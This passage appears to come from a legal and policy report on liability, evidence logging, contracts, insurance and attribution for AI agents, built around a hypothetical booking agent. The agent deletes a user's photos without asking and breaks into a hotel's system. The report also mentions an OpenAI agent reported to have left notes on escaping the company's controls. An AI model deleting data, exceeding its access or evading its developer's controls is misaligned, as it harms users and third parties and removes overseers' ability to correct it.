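- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. Recital 46 includes a product that lacks a logging function the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

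Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

Under Article 10(4), the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them despite the disclosure, and shows that they are at least likely. According to recital 48, a claimant in an AI case does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes the causal link hard to establish.

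How much the lower threshold of "likely" helps a claimant depends on the country. The recital contrasts it with national standards that often demand a high degree of probability, but in Ireland a civil claimant ordinarily needs to show only that something is more likely than not, so it may make little difference there. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

### Ana's photos, with a log and without one

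Suppose the builder hands over a complete log, which shows that the agent tried to save Ana's ticket at 21.04 and found the disk full. It looked for large folders, and at 21.06 it deleted the photo archive without asking her. Ana can now prove what happened, but she still has to show a defect. She can argue that deleting private photos to make room for a ticket is an obvious malfunction. If the court agrees, the causal link is easy to establish, since lost files are the typical result of that defect.

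A complete log could also defeat Ana's claim. It might show that the agent named the folder and asked for permission, and that she clicked "yes". Or it might show a series of disk errors and no deletion.

If the builder never recorded the agent's commands, the presumption for failing to disclose evidence probably doesn't apply, because the builder has no log at its disposal. The presumption for missing logging functions doesn't apply either, unless some law required this agent to have them. Ana could argue that the deletion was an obvious malfunction, but she would first have to show that the agent deleted the photos, and the builder would blame a failing disk.

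Ana's remaining option is Article 10(4), under which she would argue that she cannot reconstruct what an AI system did on a particular evening if nobody recorded it. The builder could reply that her difficulty comes from a missing record, not from complex technology. The wording favours Ana because it mentions technical complexity only as an example of what can cause excessive difficulties. She also has to show that a defect likely existed and likely caused the damage. The backup notice, the agent's permission to delete files and similar complaints from other customers might persuade a judge, and the builder would then have to rebut the presumption without a log.

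If Ana noticed the loss only three weeks later, after installing two system updates, she would find it much harder to show that the agent was the likely cause. Either side could therefore lose the case because of the same missing log, depending on what other evidence Ana has.

The directive does not say what happens if the builder deleted a log after Ana complained. A court might treat this as a failure to disclose, even though the builder no longer has the evidence. National law may be clearer. Under section 444 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, a judge can accept a party's account of a document if the opponent destroyed it to keep that party from using it.

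### Which AI systems must keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These include the times of each use and the input that led to a match. Other high-risk systems need traceability that suits their purpose, so a log that satisfies a regulator may not contain what a victim wants to know.

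Article 12 of the EU AI Act concerns what the system can record. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control, as IAPP explains. Data-protection law can set a different period.

Six months is a short time to keep logs when the product liability directive gives a victim three years to sue. If an AI dispatcher ranked Ana's emergency call too low and she sued after two years, the ambulance company and its supplier might already have lawfully deleted the log. It is also unclear whether deleting a log too early would trigger the presumption of a defect, because Recital 46 refers to a product without the means to log, and early deletion is a failure by the company running the product.

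Many ordinary agents don't have to keep logs under these articles. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents are not a separate category and face the high-risk duties only if they qualify as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine groups by what they do. In its analysis, customer-service, coding and sales agents mainly face transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. Agents that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness are high-risk. The European Commission (2025) cites an estimate, made while it was preparing the Act, that 85 per cent of all AI systems would face no requirements.

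That estimate is old, and all-purpose assistants may change it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines don't bind courts, but under them a general assistant could need a logging function, while Ana's booking agent would not.

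Even high-risk systems do not have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties because the technical standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. So for almost a year after the new product liability rules begin, a claimant cannot base the presumption of a defect on a breach of Article 12.

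The gap will last longer for some systems. A hiring agent released in November 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Other laws, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, may fill part of the gap. That act is due to apply in full from 11 December 2027 and requires some software to record access and changes to data. If Ana had installed the booking agent as an app after that date, she might be able to rely on that requirement.

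### Lost evidence in American courts

American law has no general rule requiring companies to record what their software does, but some laws require specific records. Since October 2025, for example, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years.

But any company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If Ana's case were in a US federal court, a letter from her lawyer about the photos would normally trigger this duty. A builder whose system deletes session logs after 30 days would then have to keep Ana's.

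Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens if electronic evidence is lost anyway. Before it can act, the court must find that the builder should have preserved the log, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms Ana's case, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting her tell the jury about the deleted log. It can go further only if the builder intended to deprive her of the evidence, and even gross carelessness does not meet that standard. If the builder did intend it, the court may presume that the log was unfavourable to the builder, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case for Ana.

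In 2023, a court applied the rule to automatic deletion in a lawsuit that the games company Epic had brought against Google. Google employees' internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless they switched the history on, and Google left that choice to them even after Epic sued. Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep evidence from its opponents. He later told the jury that it could infer the missing chats would have been unfavourable to Google.

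The table compares Ana's position under the two systems.

| Why there is no log in court | EU product liability directive | US federal court |
|---|---|---|
| The builder has it but withholds it | The court presumes a defect | The court can order disclosure and punish disobedience |
| Nobody recorded it | No presumption for that reason alone, unless the law required a logging function | No sanction |
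| The builder deleted it before it could expect a claim | Probably the same | No sanction |
| The builder carelessly lost it after Ana complained | Unclear; national law may help | Measures to cure the harm to her case |
| The builder destroyed it to keep it from her | Unclear; national law may help | The court may presume it was unfavourable, or decide for Ana |

On 3 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, 15 states demanded that OpenAI account for its conduct, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In their letter, the states told OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way to the July 2026 intrusion", as quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The letter also covered notes that an agent had left, "apparently for future versions of itself", on how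 to escape OpenAI's controls, as reported in The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

A letter like this, which is not a court order, mainly affects any later argument about preservation, because after 3 August OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not expected a lawsuit. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August that ordered OpenAI to produce documents, not just keep them. Representative Greg Casar had asked for the logs in his own letter and complained that OpenAI's reply of 31 August left them out, but a single member of Congress cannot compel a company to hand over its records.

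As of 5 December, no court appears to have issued a public order on these logs. If a court issues one in either of the pending California suits, it will apply state law instead of Rule 37(e). California judges can also punish the destruction of evidence, and jurors may consider a party's wilful suppression of evidence.

### Logs full of personal data

The log of Ana's trip could contain her passport number, her emails and the names of other people in the hotel's files. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires, and often gives people the right to have it erased. The product liability directive does not change these rules.

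The conflict is smaller once somebody has made a claim. The GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, so the builder can keep Ana's log after she complains. Keeping every customer's full log for ten years in case one of them sues would be much harder to justify.

Disclosing the log raises the same problem for other people whose data is in it. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a Swedish construction company claimed payment for work on an office building. The customer disputed the hours and asked for the staff register, which the company had to keep for tax purposes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR applied to the request, and that the national judge had to weigh the workers' interests and consider safeguards, such as replacing their names with pseudonyms. A judge in Ana's case could likewise order disclosure of the log without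 the names of the hotel's guests.

*The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and suspected that deleted ChatGPT conversations contained evidence. In May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete or privacy law might require it to erase. OpenAI objected that this overrode its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep saving new logs ended that September after the parties reached an agreement.

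The court's later order on disclosure was narrower. Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and hand over only relevant conversations. The judges thought the smaller number, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality order protected users well enough. Removing such details may be harder with an agent's log, because the hotel's address or the name of a deleted folder could be the evidence a claimant needs.

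Privacy law can also help a victim get evidence. The GDPR lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a German dentist had to give a patient a first copy of his records free of charge, even though the patient suspected a mistake in his treatment and wanted the records for a possible claim. Ana could make a similar request to the builder before deciding whether to sue, and might receive much of her session log. A hotel company could not, because only human beings have this right.

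### Before there is a defendant

Ana knows whom to sue over her photos, but the hotel still cannot tell whose agent logged in. If the agent destroyed a guest's private files there, the guest would face the same problem, because Article 9 lets the guest demand evidence only from a defendant.

The American duty to preserve evidence has the same limit. If neither the travel firm nor the builder knows that the agent entered the hotel's system, neither has a reason to expect a lawsuit, so both can keep deleting logs on their usual schedule. By the time the hotel traces the agent, the record of what it did may be gone without anybody having broken a rule. The AI Act's logging duties would not solve this even if they applied to the booking agent, because they give an outsider no way to find out which company's logs to ask for. The 15 attorneys general knew where to send their letter on 3 August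 because OpenAI had identified itself on 21 July.

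## Can contracts or insurance move the loss to someone else?

A company that expects claims over its AI agent can arrange for someone else to bear the loss, either through clauses in its contracts with customers and suppliers or by buying insurance.

### What a contract can change

Suppose the travel firm rents the booking agent from the builder. The agent buys Ana the wrong ticket, and the firm refunds her 600 euros and wants the builder to reimburse it. Their contract can put the loss on either company, because the default rule applies only if they have not agreed otherwise.

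The hotel isn't a party to that contract, so if the law lets it sue the builder for negligence, the contract can't block or reduce its claim. Once the builder has paid, an *indemnity* in the contract, a promise to cover someone else's loss, could let it recover the money from the travel firm. If the travel firm is insolvent, the builder bears the loss.

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) argues that contracts should place a risk on the party best able to understand and control it. For a booking agent, that would usually mean dividing the risk, since the builder tests the agent and the travel firm decides which accounts the agent can reach. In practice, the customer usually bears the risk of an agent's actions unless it negotiates hard, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026). Suppliers typically offer their software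 "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy.

### The terms of three developers

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for actions its agents, called "dots", take on their behalf. Customers must set limits, give clear instructions and review what the agents do. They are also responsible for purchases and must raise errors with their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to terms of service, dates these rules to 30 September.

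The meaning of "on your behalf" is open to argument. An agent that buys the wrong ticket is still acting for Ana, but if it broke into a hotel's computers, she could reasonably deny that it did so on her behalf.

OpenAI indemnifies business customers against claims that its models' output infringes someone's intellectual property. This would not cover losses from a wrong ticket, a deleted archive or a break-in. The indemnity also does not apply if the customer ignored OpenAI's safety features or combined the output with other companies' products. The second exception could exclude much of what an agent does, since agents work by combining a model with other software. Preview and beta features have no indemnity.

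A separate contract covers "Business Agents", chatbots that companies set up inside ChatGPT. Its first version, published on 10 November, appeared to make businesses give up some claims unrelated to these agents. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI revised the contract on 18 November after press enquiries, and that businesses now give up claims arising from their own agents. One lawyer told Digiday that a business could still sue for damages.

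Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for everything they type and for all "Actions". Users also promise that directing Claude, Anthropic's model, to take actions will not break the law. Anthropic has offered commercial customers an indemnity against copyright claims since January 2024. Businesses that use Claude through Amazon's cloud must report promptly if they think somebody has compromised their account, under Anthropic's terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

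Meta's wording appears to be the strictest. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large, unnamed provider whose updated Commercial Terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The provider is almost certainly Meta, whose new Commercial Terms took effect on 30 October. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the clause, under which customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of the AI features and the resulting content, so Dickinson Wright's paraphrase is fair. The clause doesn't mention agents' actions specifically, but "any and all risks" is broad enough to include them.

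The phrase "solely responsible" is not new. OpenAI's *Business terms*, which appear to be older, make customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". In March 2026 Meta also applied the phrase to people who run agents on Moltbook, its social network for AI agents. Moltbook's earlier rules described the agents as responsible for their own posts, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

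Business customers may also have to indemnify the developer. OpenAI's terms require them to cover third-party claims arising from their use of its services, and Meta's Business AI Terms do the same for claims arising from their Business Agents. If a Meta Business Agent misstates a shop's refund policy to a shopper on WhatsApp, the shopper can claim against the shop. If the shopper sues Meta instead, the shop may have to pay for Meta's defence.

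| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for what the agent does | The customer, who must also supervise it | The user, under the consumer terms | The business customer |
| Indemnity | OpenAI covers some intellectual-property claims; business customers cover third-party claims against OpenAI over their use of its services | Anthropic covers some copyright claims against commercial customers | The customer covers claims against Meta over its Business Agent |
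| Cap on the developer's liability | Typically the previous 12 months' fees | Typically the previous 12 months' fees | The greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' payments, in the terms before 30 October 2026 |

*AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* (Barry) describes the caps for OpenAI and Anthropic as the industry norm. A large customer may negotiate a higher cap. ConductAtlas quotes Meta's cap.

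OpenAI's business agreement also has a clause expressly denying any agency relationship, according to Loyal Agents, a project that compares the terms of AI assistants. Such a clause would not necessarily protect a company in Workday's position. American courts look at how the parties deal with each other, regardless of the label in their contract, and a job applicant who sues under discrimination law never agreed to the clause.

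### Where exclusions stop working

The revised EU Product Liability Directive bars companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person. If a defect in the agent destroyed Ana's photos, the builder owes her the 450-euro repair bill even if she accepted terms that set its liability at zero.

The directive does not cover Ana's ticket, so for that she would have to rely on consumer law. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. A clause in which the travel firm disclaims responsibility for its own agent's bookings would probably fail that test. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that a judge generally cannot rewrite an unfair term into a milder one, so a firm that drafts a clause too broadly can lose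 all of it.

Ana's position is even stronger if the ticket was part of a package holiday. EU travel law makes the trader liable for errors in the booking process unless the traveller or extraordinary circumstances caused them, and a contract cannot remove this protection.

American law gives customers less protection, but it also limits what a contract can exclude. In California, a contract cannot exempt a company from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. The state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this rule also invalidates clauses that only cap damages for wilful injury. If a builder deliberately let its agent destroy customers' files, a cap in the contract would not protect the builder. Caps on liability for an ordinary breach of contract remain valid.

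The senators' AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents. Dickinson Wright describes the law and these contracts as moving in opposite directions, but they conflict less than that suggests. No contract would bind a prosecutor or the hotel, and courts generally refuse to enforce an indemnity for a criminal penalty. But a developer that had to pay civil damages could try to pass them on to a business customer, so the bill could increase what customers owe under contracts they have already accepted.

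### After one company has paid

Suppose a faulty model makes the booking agent delete the files of 200 customers, and the builder pays each of them 450 euros, or 90,000 in total. The builder can try to recover part of this from the model developer, but the product liability directive doesn't stop their contract from limiting the amount, because its ban on exclusions protects only the injured person. If the contract caps the developer's liability at the 20,000 euros the builder pays it each year, the builder will bear at least 70,000 itself.

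A company can also owe its customer more than the company's supplier owes it in turn. The travel firm may have to answer for a wrong booking even if everyone was careful. In Britain, a contract for services carries an implied promise of reasonable care and skill. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that a supplier can keep this promise by developing the agent carefully, even if the agent makes a mistake. Many contracts replace the promise with a duty to follow "good industry practice". For agents, the article suggests, this might include testing before release, starting with narrow tasks, and detecting and logging incidents. A supplier with good incident records could then defend itself more easily if the travel firm asked for its money back.

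English courts can strike out an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms even when the customer is a business, but they are reluctant to do so if the business had lawyers and could have bargained. The travel firm can also protect itself in its contracts with corporate clients. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recommends defining what the AI is for, requiring human review where appropriate, and drafting limits on liability carefully.

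### What general liability policies now exclude

Many businesses have general liability insurance, which pays when they are legally liable for injury or property damage. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many insurers use. It has drafted three optional exclusions for generative AI, all with a January 2026 edition date.

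The broadest of the new generative AI exclusions, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and property damage, as well as "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A narrower form from the Insurance Services Office, CG 40 48, excludes only personal and advertising injury. The Insurance Services Office's form CG 35 08, *Exclusion* (2025), applies to policies covering a company's products and completed work, and excludes injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI.

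The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model fits this definition because it acts by producing text and code. American courts usually read "arising out of" broadly, so the exclusion can apply even if the AI was not the only cause of the loss. The exclusion in CG 35 08 has no exception for a company that monitors its agents or keeps action logs.

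These exclusions would change little for Ana or the hotel. A standard American general liability policy does not treat electronic data as tangible property, so it would not have covered the photos anyway, and the price of a wrong ticket is neither an injury nor property damage. The exclusions matter more where software has physical effects. If an agent that manages a hotel's heating overheats a boiler and scalds a guest, the hotel's policy might no longer cover the claim.

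Claims like Ana's are more likely to fall under professional or technology liability policies. Fenwick's *End Silent AI* explains that these policies, along with cyber insurance, traditionally covered AI risks without mentioning them. Insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, and more often exclude it than agree to cover it. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that include professional liability. If such exclusions spread, a company could lose cover for the financial losses that agents easily cause.

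It is hard to tell how many policies contain the new wording. Big I, an association of insurance agents, reported before the launch that Verisk had seen great interest from insurers. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have since moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions, but neither source gives a figure.

### Policies written for AI errors

Some insurers are selling cover for AI errors while others are removing it. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London launched such cover through a startup called Armilla. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), it covers claims against a business by customers or third parties harmed by an underperforming AI product. The same source discusses the Air Canada decision as an example of this exposure.

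Armilla explained at the launch that "underperforming" meant performing worse than when the insurer first assessed the system, so a mistake would not be enough by itself. If a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent, the policy could pay. If it stayed at 95 per cent, a customer misled by a wrong answer might still have a good claim against the business, but the policy would not necessarily cover it. A business needs performance records to show a decline.

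The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup that combines insurance with audits, has a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. It requires logging the system's actions and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

### Would insurers demand records?

Insurers could make action logs and agent identifiers a condition of cover. They must estimate how often something goes wrong and how much it costs, and they can charge careful companies less only if they can tell which ones are careful. Cyber insurance offers a precedent. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many insurers began to require *multi-factor authentication*, a second proof of identity at login, and companies that had postponed it for years adopted it to get cover.

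The opposing argument is that cyber insurers learned from thousands of claims, but there have been very few claims over agents. One company's log is little evidence of how often agents fail elsewhere. Insurers also worry about many losses occurring at once. A faulty update to a widely used model could cause claims from thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas a fire at one hotel does not make fires at others more likely. Excluding the risk is simpler than studying it, and ISO's forms already supply the wording.

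For now, the second argument describes the general market better. The first applies to specialist insurers, which cannot exclude the risk they exist to cover. Their demand for records will affect few developers unless customers or the law require agents to be insured.

Exclusions can also discourage companies from keeping records of what their agents do. An American insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. Suppose the scalded guest sues the hotel, and nobody can tell whether the agent or a worn valve overheated the boiler. A log showing that the agent did it would let the insurer refuse to pay, so the hotel may be better off without one. If the hotel had instead bought a policy that covers AI errors, it would want a log to prove that the agent was the cause.

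An insurer that has paid for a loss can usually take over its customer's claim against whoever caused it, a right called *subrogation*. This gives the insurer its own reason to want technical attribution. If the travel firm's insurer pays Ana, it can pursue the builder, but any cap the firm accepted on the builder's liability also limits what the insurer can recover.

The hotel whose system Ana's agent entered might have bought cyber insurance. Such a policy typically pays for investigating an intrusion and restoring the systems, and sometimes for lost bookings, without requiring the hotel to identify the intruder. The hotel could recover some of its loss while the travel firm and the builder paid nothing. The hotel's insurer could seek repayment from them only if it could find out whose agent had logged in.

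## Do these rules reward developers for building attribution in or for leaving it out?

When building an agent, a developer decides whether outsiders can recognise it and whether anyone can later reconstruct what it did. Liability law can influence both choices, because an agent identifier helps more victims find the developer and an action log affects how many of their claims succeed.

### An invented example

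Suppose one developer trains a model and builds an agent on it. Over a year, the agent causes 100 harms to strangers such as Ana's hotel. Each harm costs the victim $10,000, and 40 of them result from the developer's carelessness. If the agent carries an identifier, the victims trace all 100 harms to the developer. Without an identifier, they trace only 50, including 20 that were the developer's fault. If the developer keeps a log, the log correctly shows in every traced case whether the developer was at fault. These numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

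The developer's bill depends on which rule applies:

- Under a *proof rule*, the victim must prove that the developer was at fault. Without a log, victims manage this in only a quarter of the traced cases where it is true.
- Under a *presumption rule*, the court presumes fault if there is no log, and the presumption stands in 80 per cent of traced cases.
- Under a *strict rule*, the developer pays for every traced harm, however careful it was.

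| What the developer builds | Proof rule | Presumption rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and log | $400,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Identifier only | $100,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Log only | $200,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Neither | $50,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |

For example, if an agent has an identifier but no log, victims under the proof rule can trace all 40 careless harms but prove only ten, so the developer pays 100,000 dollars. Under the presumption rule, the developer pays 800,000 dollars for the same design, because it does not rebut the presumption in 80 of the 100 cases, including at least 40 in which it had been careful.

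The proof rule rewards a developer for leaving out both logs and identifiers. Adding both makes its bill eight times as large, although the agent is no more dangerous. Under the presumption rule, a log halves the bill because the developer can use it to clear itself in cases where it took care. Under the strict rule, a log makes no difference because nobody needs to prove fault. An identifier doubles the bill under every rule, with or without a log. A developer that considered only these bills would keep a private log under the presumption rule and would never label its agent.

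Real law mixes these rules. An ordinary negligence claim resembles the proof rule, even in California, where section 1714.46 removes a defence but leaves the burden of proof with the victim. The revised EU Product Liability Directive falls between the proof rule and the presumption rule, because a missing log alone doesn't create a presumption. Bertolini's proposal to make operators of high-risk AI pay without proof of carelessness would be close to the strict rule.

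### Changing the assumptions

Under the presumption rule, a log saves the developer money only if the presumption stands more often than the developer is actually at fault. If judges let it stand in 30 per cent of cases, a labelled agent would cost the developer 300,000 dollars without a log and 400,000 with one. A log also loses money for a very careless developer. If 90 out of 100 harms were its own fault, it would pay 900,000 dollars with a log and 800,000 without. A presumption therefore encourages careful developers to keep logs but may lead the most careless ones to stop.

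An identifier also matters less when victims already know whose agent harmed them, as Ana does. If they could trace 95 harms without one, adding it would raise the bill by only about five per cent. The incentive to leave agents unlabelled is strongest where the victims are strangers, who also have no contract to rely on.

An identifier can save the developer money if people blame the developer for other companies' agents. Suppose all the developer's agents carry a reliable identifier, so the lack of one shows that an agent belongs to someone else. Under the strict rule, the identifier would save more than it costs if it spared the developer from compensating more than 50 victims of other companies' agents. That is a lot of mistaken judgments, but a company with a very well-known agent might worry about them.

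The example also leaves out what a developer learns from its records. If a log helps the developer fix faults, the strict rule rewards logging too, because each harm prevented saves the developer 10,000 dollars. Under the proof rule, however, a developer with a labelled agent would need its log to prevent three quarters of the careless harms just to break even.

A fourth possible rule would make the user answer for whatever the agent does. The developer would pay nothing in every row, so it would have little at stake and would build what its customers want. Those customers may want a log to show that their instructions were reasonable, but they would have the same reason to avoid an identifier that the developer had. For hacking claims, the Perplexity ruling works somewhat like this rule, since the court treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon. Terms that make customers "solely responsible"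 have a similar effect between the developer and its customers, though they do not bind the victims.

### Other reasons to build it, or not to

Business customers want evidence that shifts the blame to someone else. A travel firm that has refunded Ana would like to show that the agent ignored the firm's settings, while the builder would like to show that the agent followed them. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a standard of care under which an agent must describe each high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. If a user knowingly switches such an agent to autonomous mode, the log records that choice and can help the developer defend itself. The invented example leaves out this benefit because it has only one defendant.

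Some businesses will deal only with agents they can recognise. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists several payment-industry systems for this. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant authenticate an agent, while Google's Agent Payments Protocol attaches the user's signed authorisation to the details of a purchase. A shopping agent is worthless if no shop will serve it, so its developer may care more about access to customers than about a larger legal bill.

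But an agent that sites can identify is also easier to block, as Amazon wanted to do with Perplexity's assistant. If a site blocks every labelled agent, developers have a reason to leave the label off. Websites therefore can't be relied on to encourage labelling unless they are willing to let some labelled agents in.

Being open can benefit a developer's reputation, provided that customers can tell good developers from bad ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that sold websites a seal for their privacy policies in the early days of the web but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Certificates for agents could likewise attract untrustworthy developers if nobody verifies them.

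Fear of liability can also lead companies to hide what they learn. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that after an incident, insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and suppress forensic findings that might prove negligence. It cites evidence from cyber insurance and states that there is no reason AI should be different. One would expect this behavior under the proof rule in the example.

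Lawmakers can press for openness without changing who pays for harm. At the Senate hearing in September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked the government and AI companies to publish more about incidents involving unwanted agent behaviour, as Krishnan reports. Several senators agreed, but the hearing ended without consensus on what to do next.

These legal bills matter little to a developer that cannot pay them. Parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they may cause have too little reason to take care, because they cannot lose more than they own (Shavell, 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). Suppose the developer in the example has only 150,000 dollars. Under the presumption rule, all four of its possible bills exceed that amount, so it loses everything whichever design it chooses and gains nothing by keeping a log.

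Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this problem from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. An identifier helps only with disappearing defendants, so the hotel might learn which start-up's agent broke in and still recover nothing.

If companies might be unable to pay for the harm they cause, one remedy is to require them to have minimum assets or liability insurance before they operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve companies' incentive to reduce risk if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weakens it if they cannot. Action logs would help insurers observe this, so a legal duty to insure agents could create demand for logs. The duty would also keep some small developers out of the market, including careful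 ones.

### What could be built, and what it would prove

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one conversation or task. The ID combines a unique string with information such as the deployer's name, the system's safety documentation or earlier incidents. It could also link an agent to any agents it creates. In one scenario, a user's agent launches several others to make scam calls. The telephone company stores the ID behind each call, and investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might also trace the calls through internet addresses, so the ID may only save time.

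An ID is useful only if it is hard to forge. The recipient has to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the named issuer issued it, and that the agent presenting it hasn't copied it from another agent. Digital signatures and similar techniques can help with all three, but the recipient must still trust the issuer.

A model's name is not enough to establish who is responsible for an agent's actions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical network intrusion in which the logs show an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". The name points to Anthropic, but the agent appears to have received its prompts from an Alexa device and a fictional company named MeshBoost.

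*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to establish who gave an agent its instructions. A website could verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The system extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards people already use to let an app read their calendar or to sign in to one site with an account from another. Ana could authorise her agent to buy a flight on a named booking site for up to 600 euros. The site would enforce the limit, so Ana would not have to rely on the agent to obey a written instruction.

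The table shows what the hotel might learn if Ana's agent had used each of these tools.

| Tool | What it could prove to the hotel | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Which instance logged in and who deployed it | Who gave the instructions, unless the ID links to a user |
| Identity binding | Which person or company is connected with the agent | Whether that person or company must pay |
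| Certification | That somebody vouched for the agent, for example for its human oversight | Whether the claim was still true that evening |
| Authenticated delegation | That Ana authorised a trip, not the use of a receptionist's account | Why the agent exceeded its permission |
| Action log | What the agent did and in what order | Whether a careful company would have prevented it |

The first four tools work only if the agent presents its credentials or the hotel's system requires them. A login page that accepts any valid password will admit an agent without checking whom it acts for. None of the tools determines who should be liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes these proposals as binding an agent to a user or deployer "at the technical layer".

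Some unlabelled agents can still be traced through the logs of the company hosting the model. Chocron and Gressel note that ordinary investigations can connect those logs with what the victim saw, but each investigation takes time and the cooperation of several organisations. Their method, which plants signals for the host to search for, is meant to make this faster without requiring agents to reveal their operators all the time. It does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

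The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on common practices. In a February concept paper, NIST (2026) asked how organisations should identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to prevent anyone from later denying an action. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which announces a conference session on what NIST learned from them. In a post about the comments, NIST says that many of the security problems have troubled identity management for decades.

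The project has not progressed much beyond consultation. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, calls it a "potential" project and says the centre plans to use public comments to draft a description. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses where the original paper wrote "AI".) The centre produces practical guidance, so even a finished project would not by itself oblige developers to label their agents.

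### What developers do now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of current practice. It records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used or commercially important agents, selected from 95 candidates. The information comes from public sources up to 31 December 2025. The sample includes chat assistants, browser agents and tools businesses use to build their own agents. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

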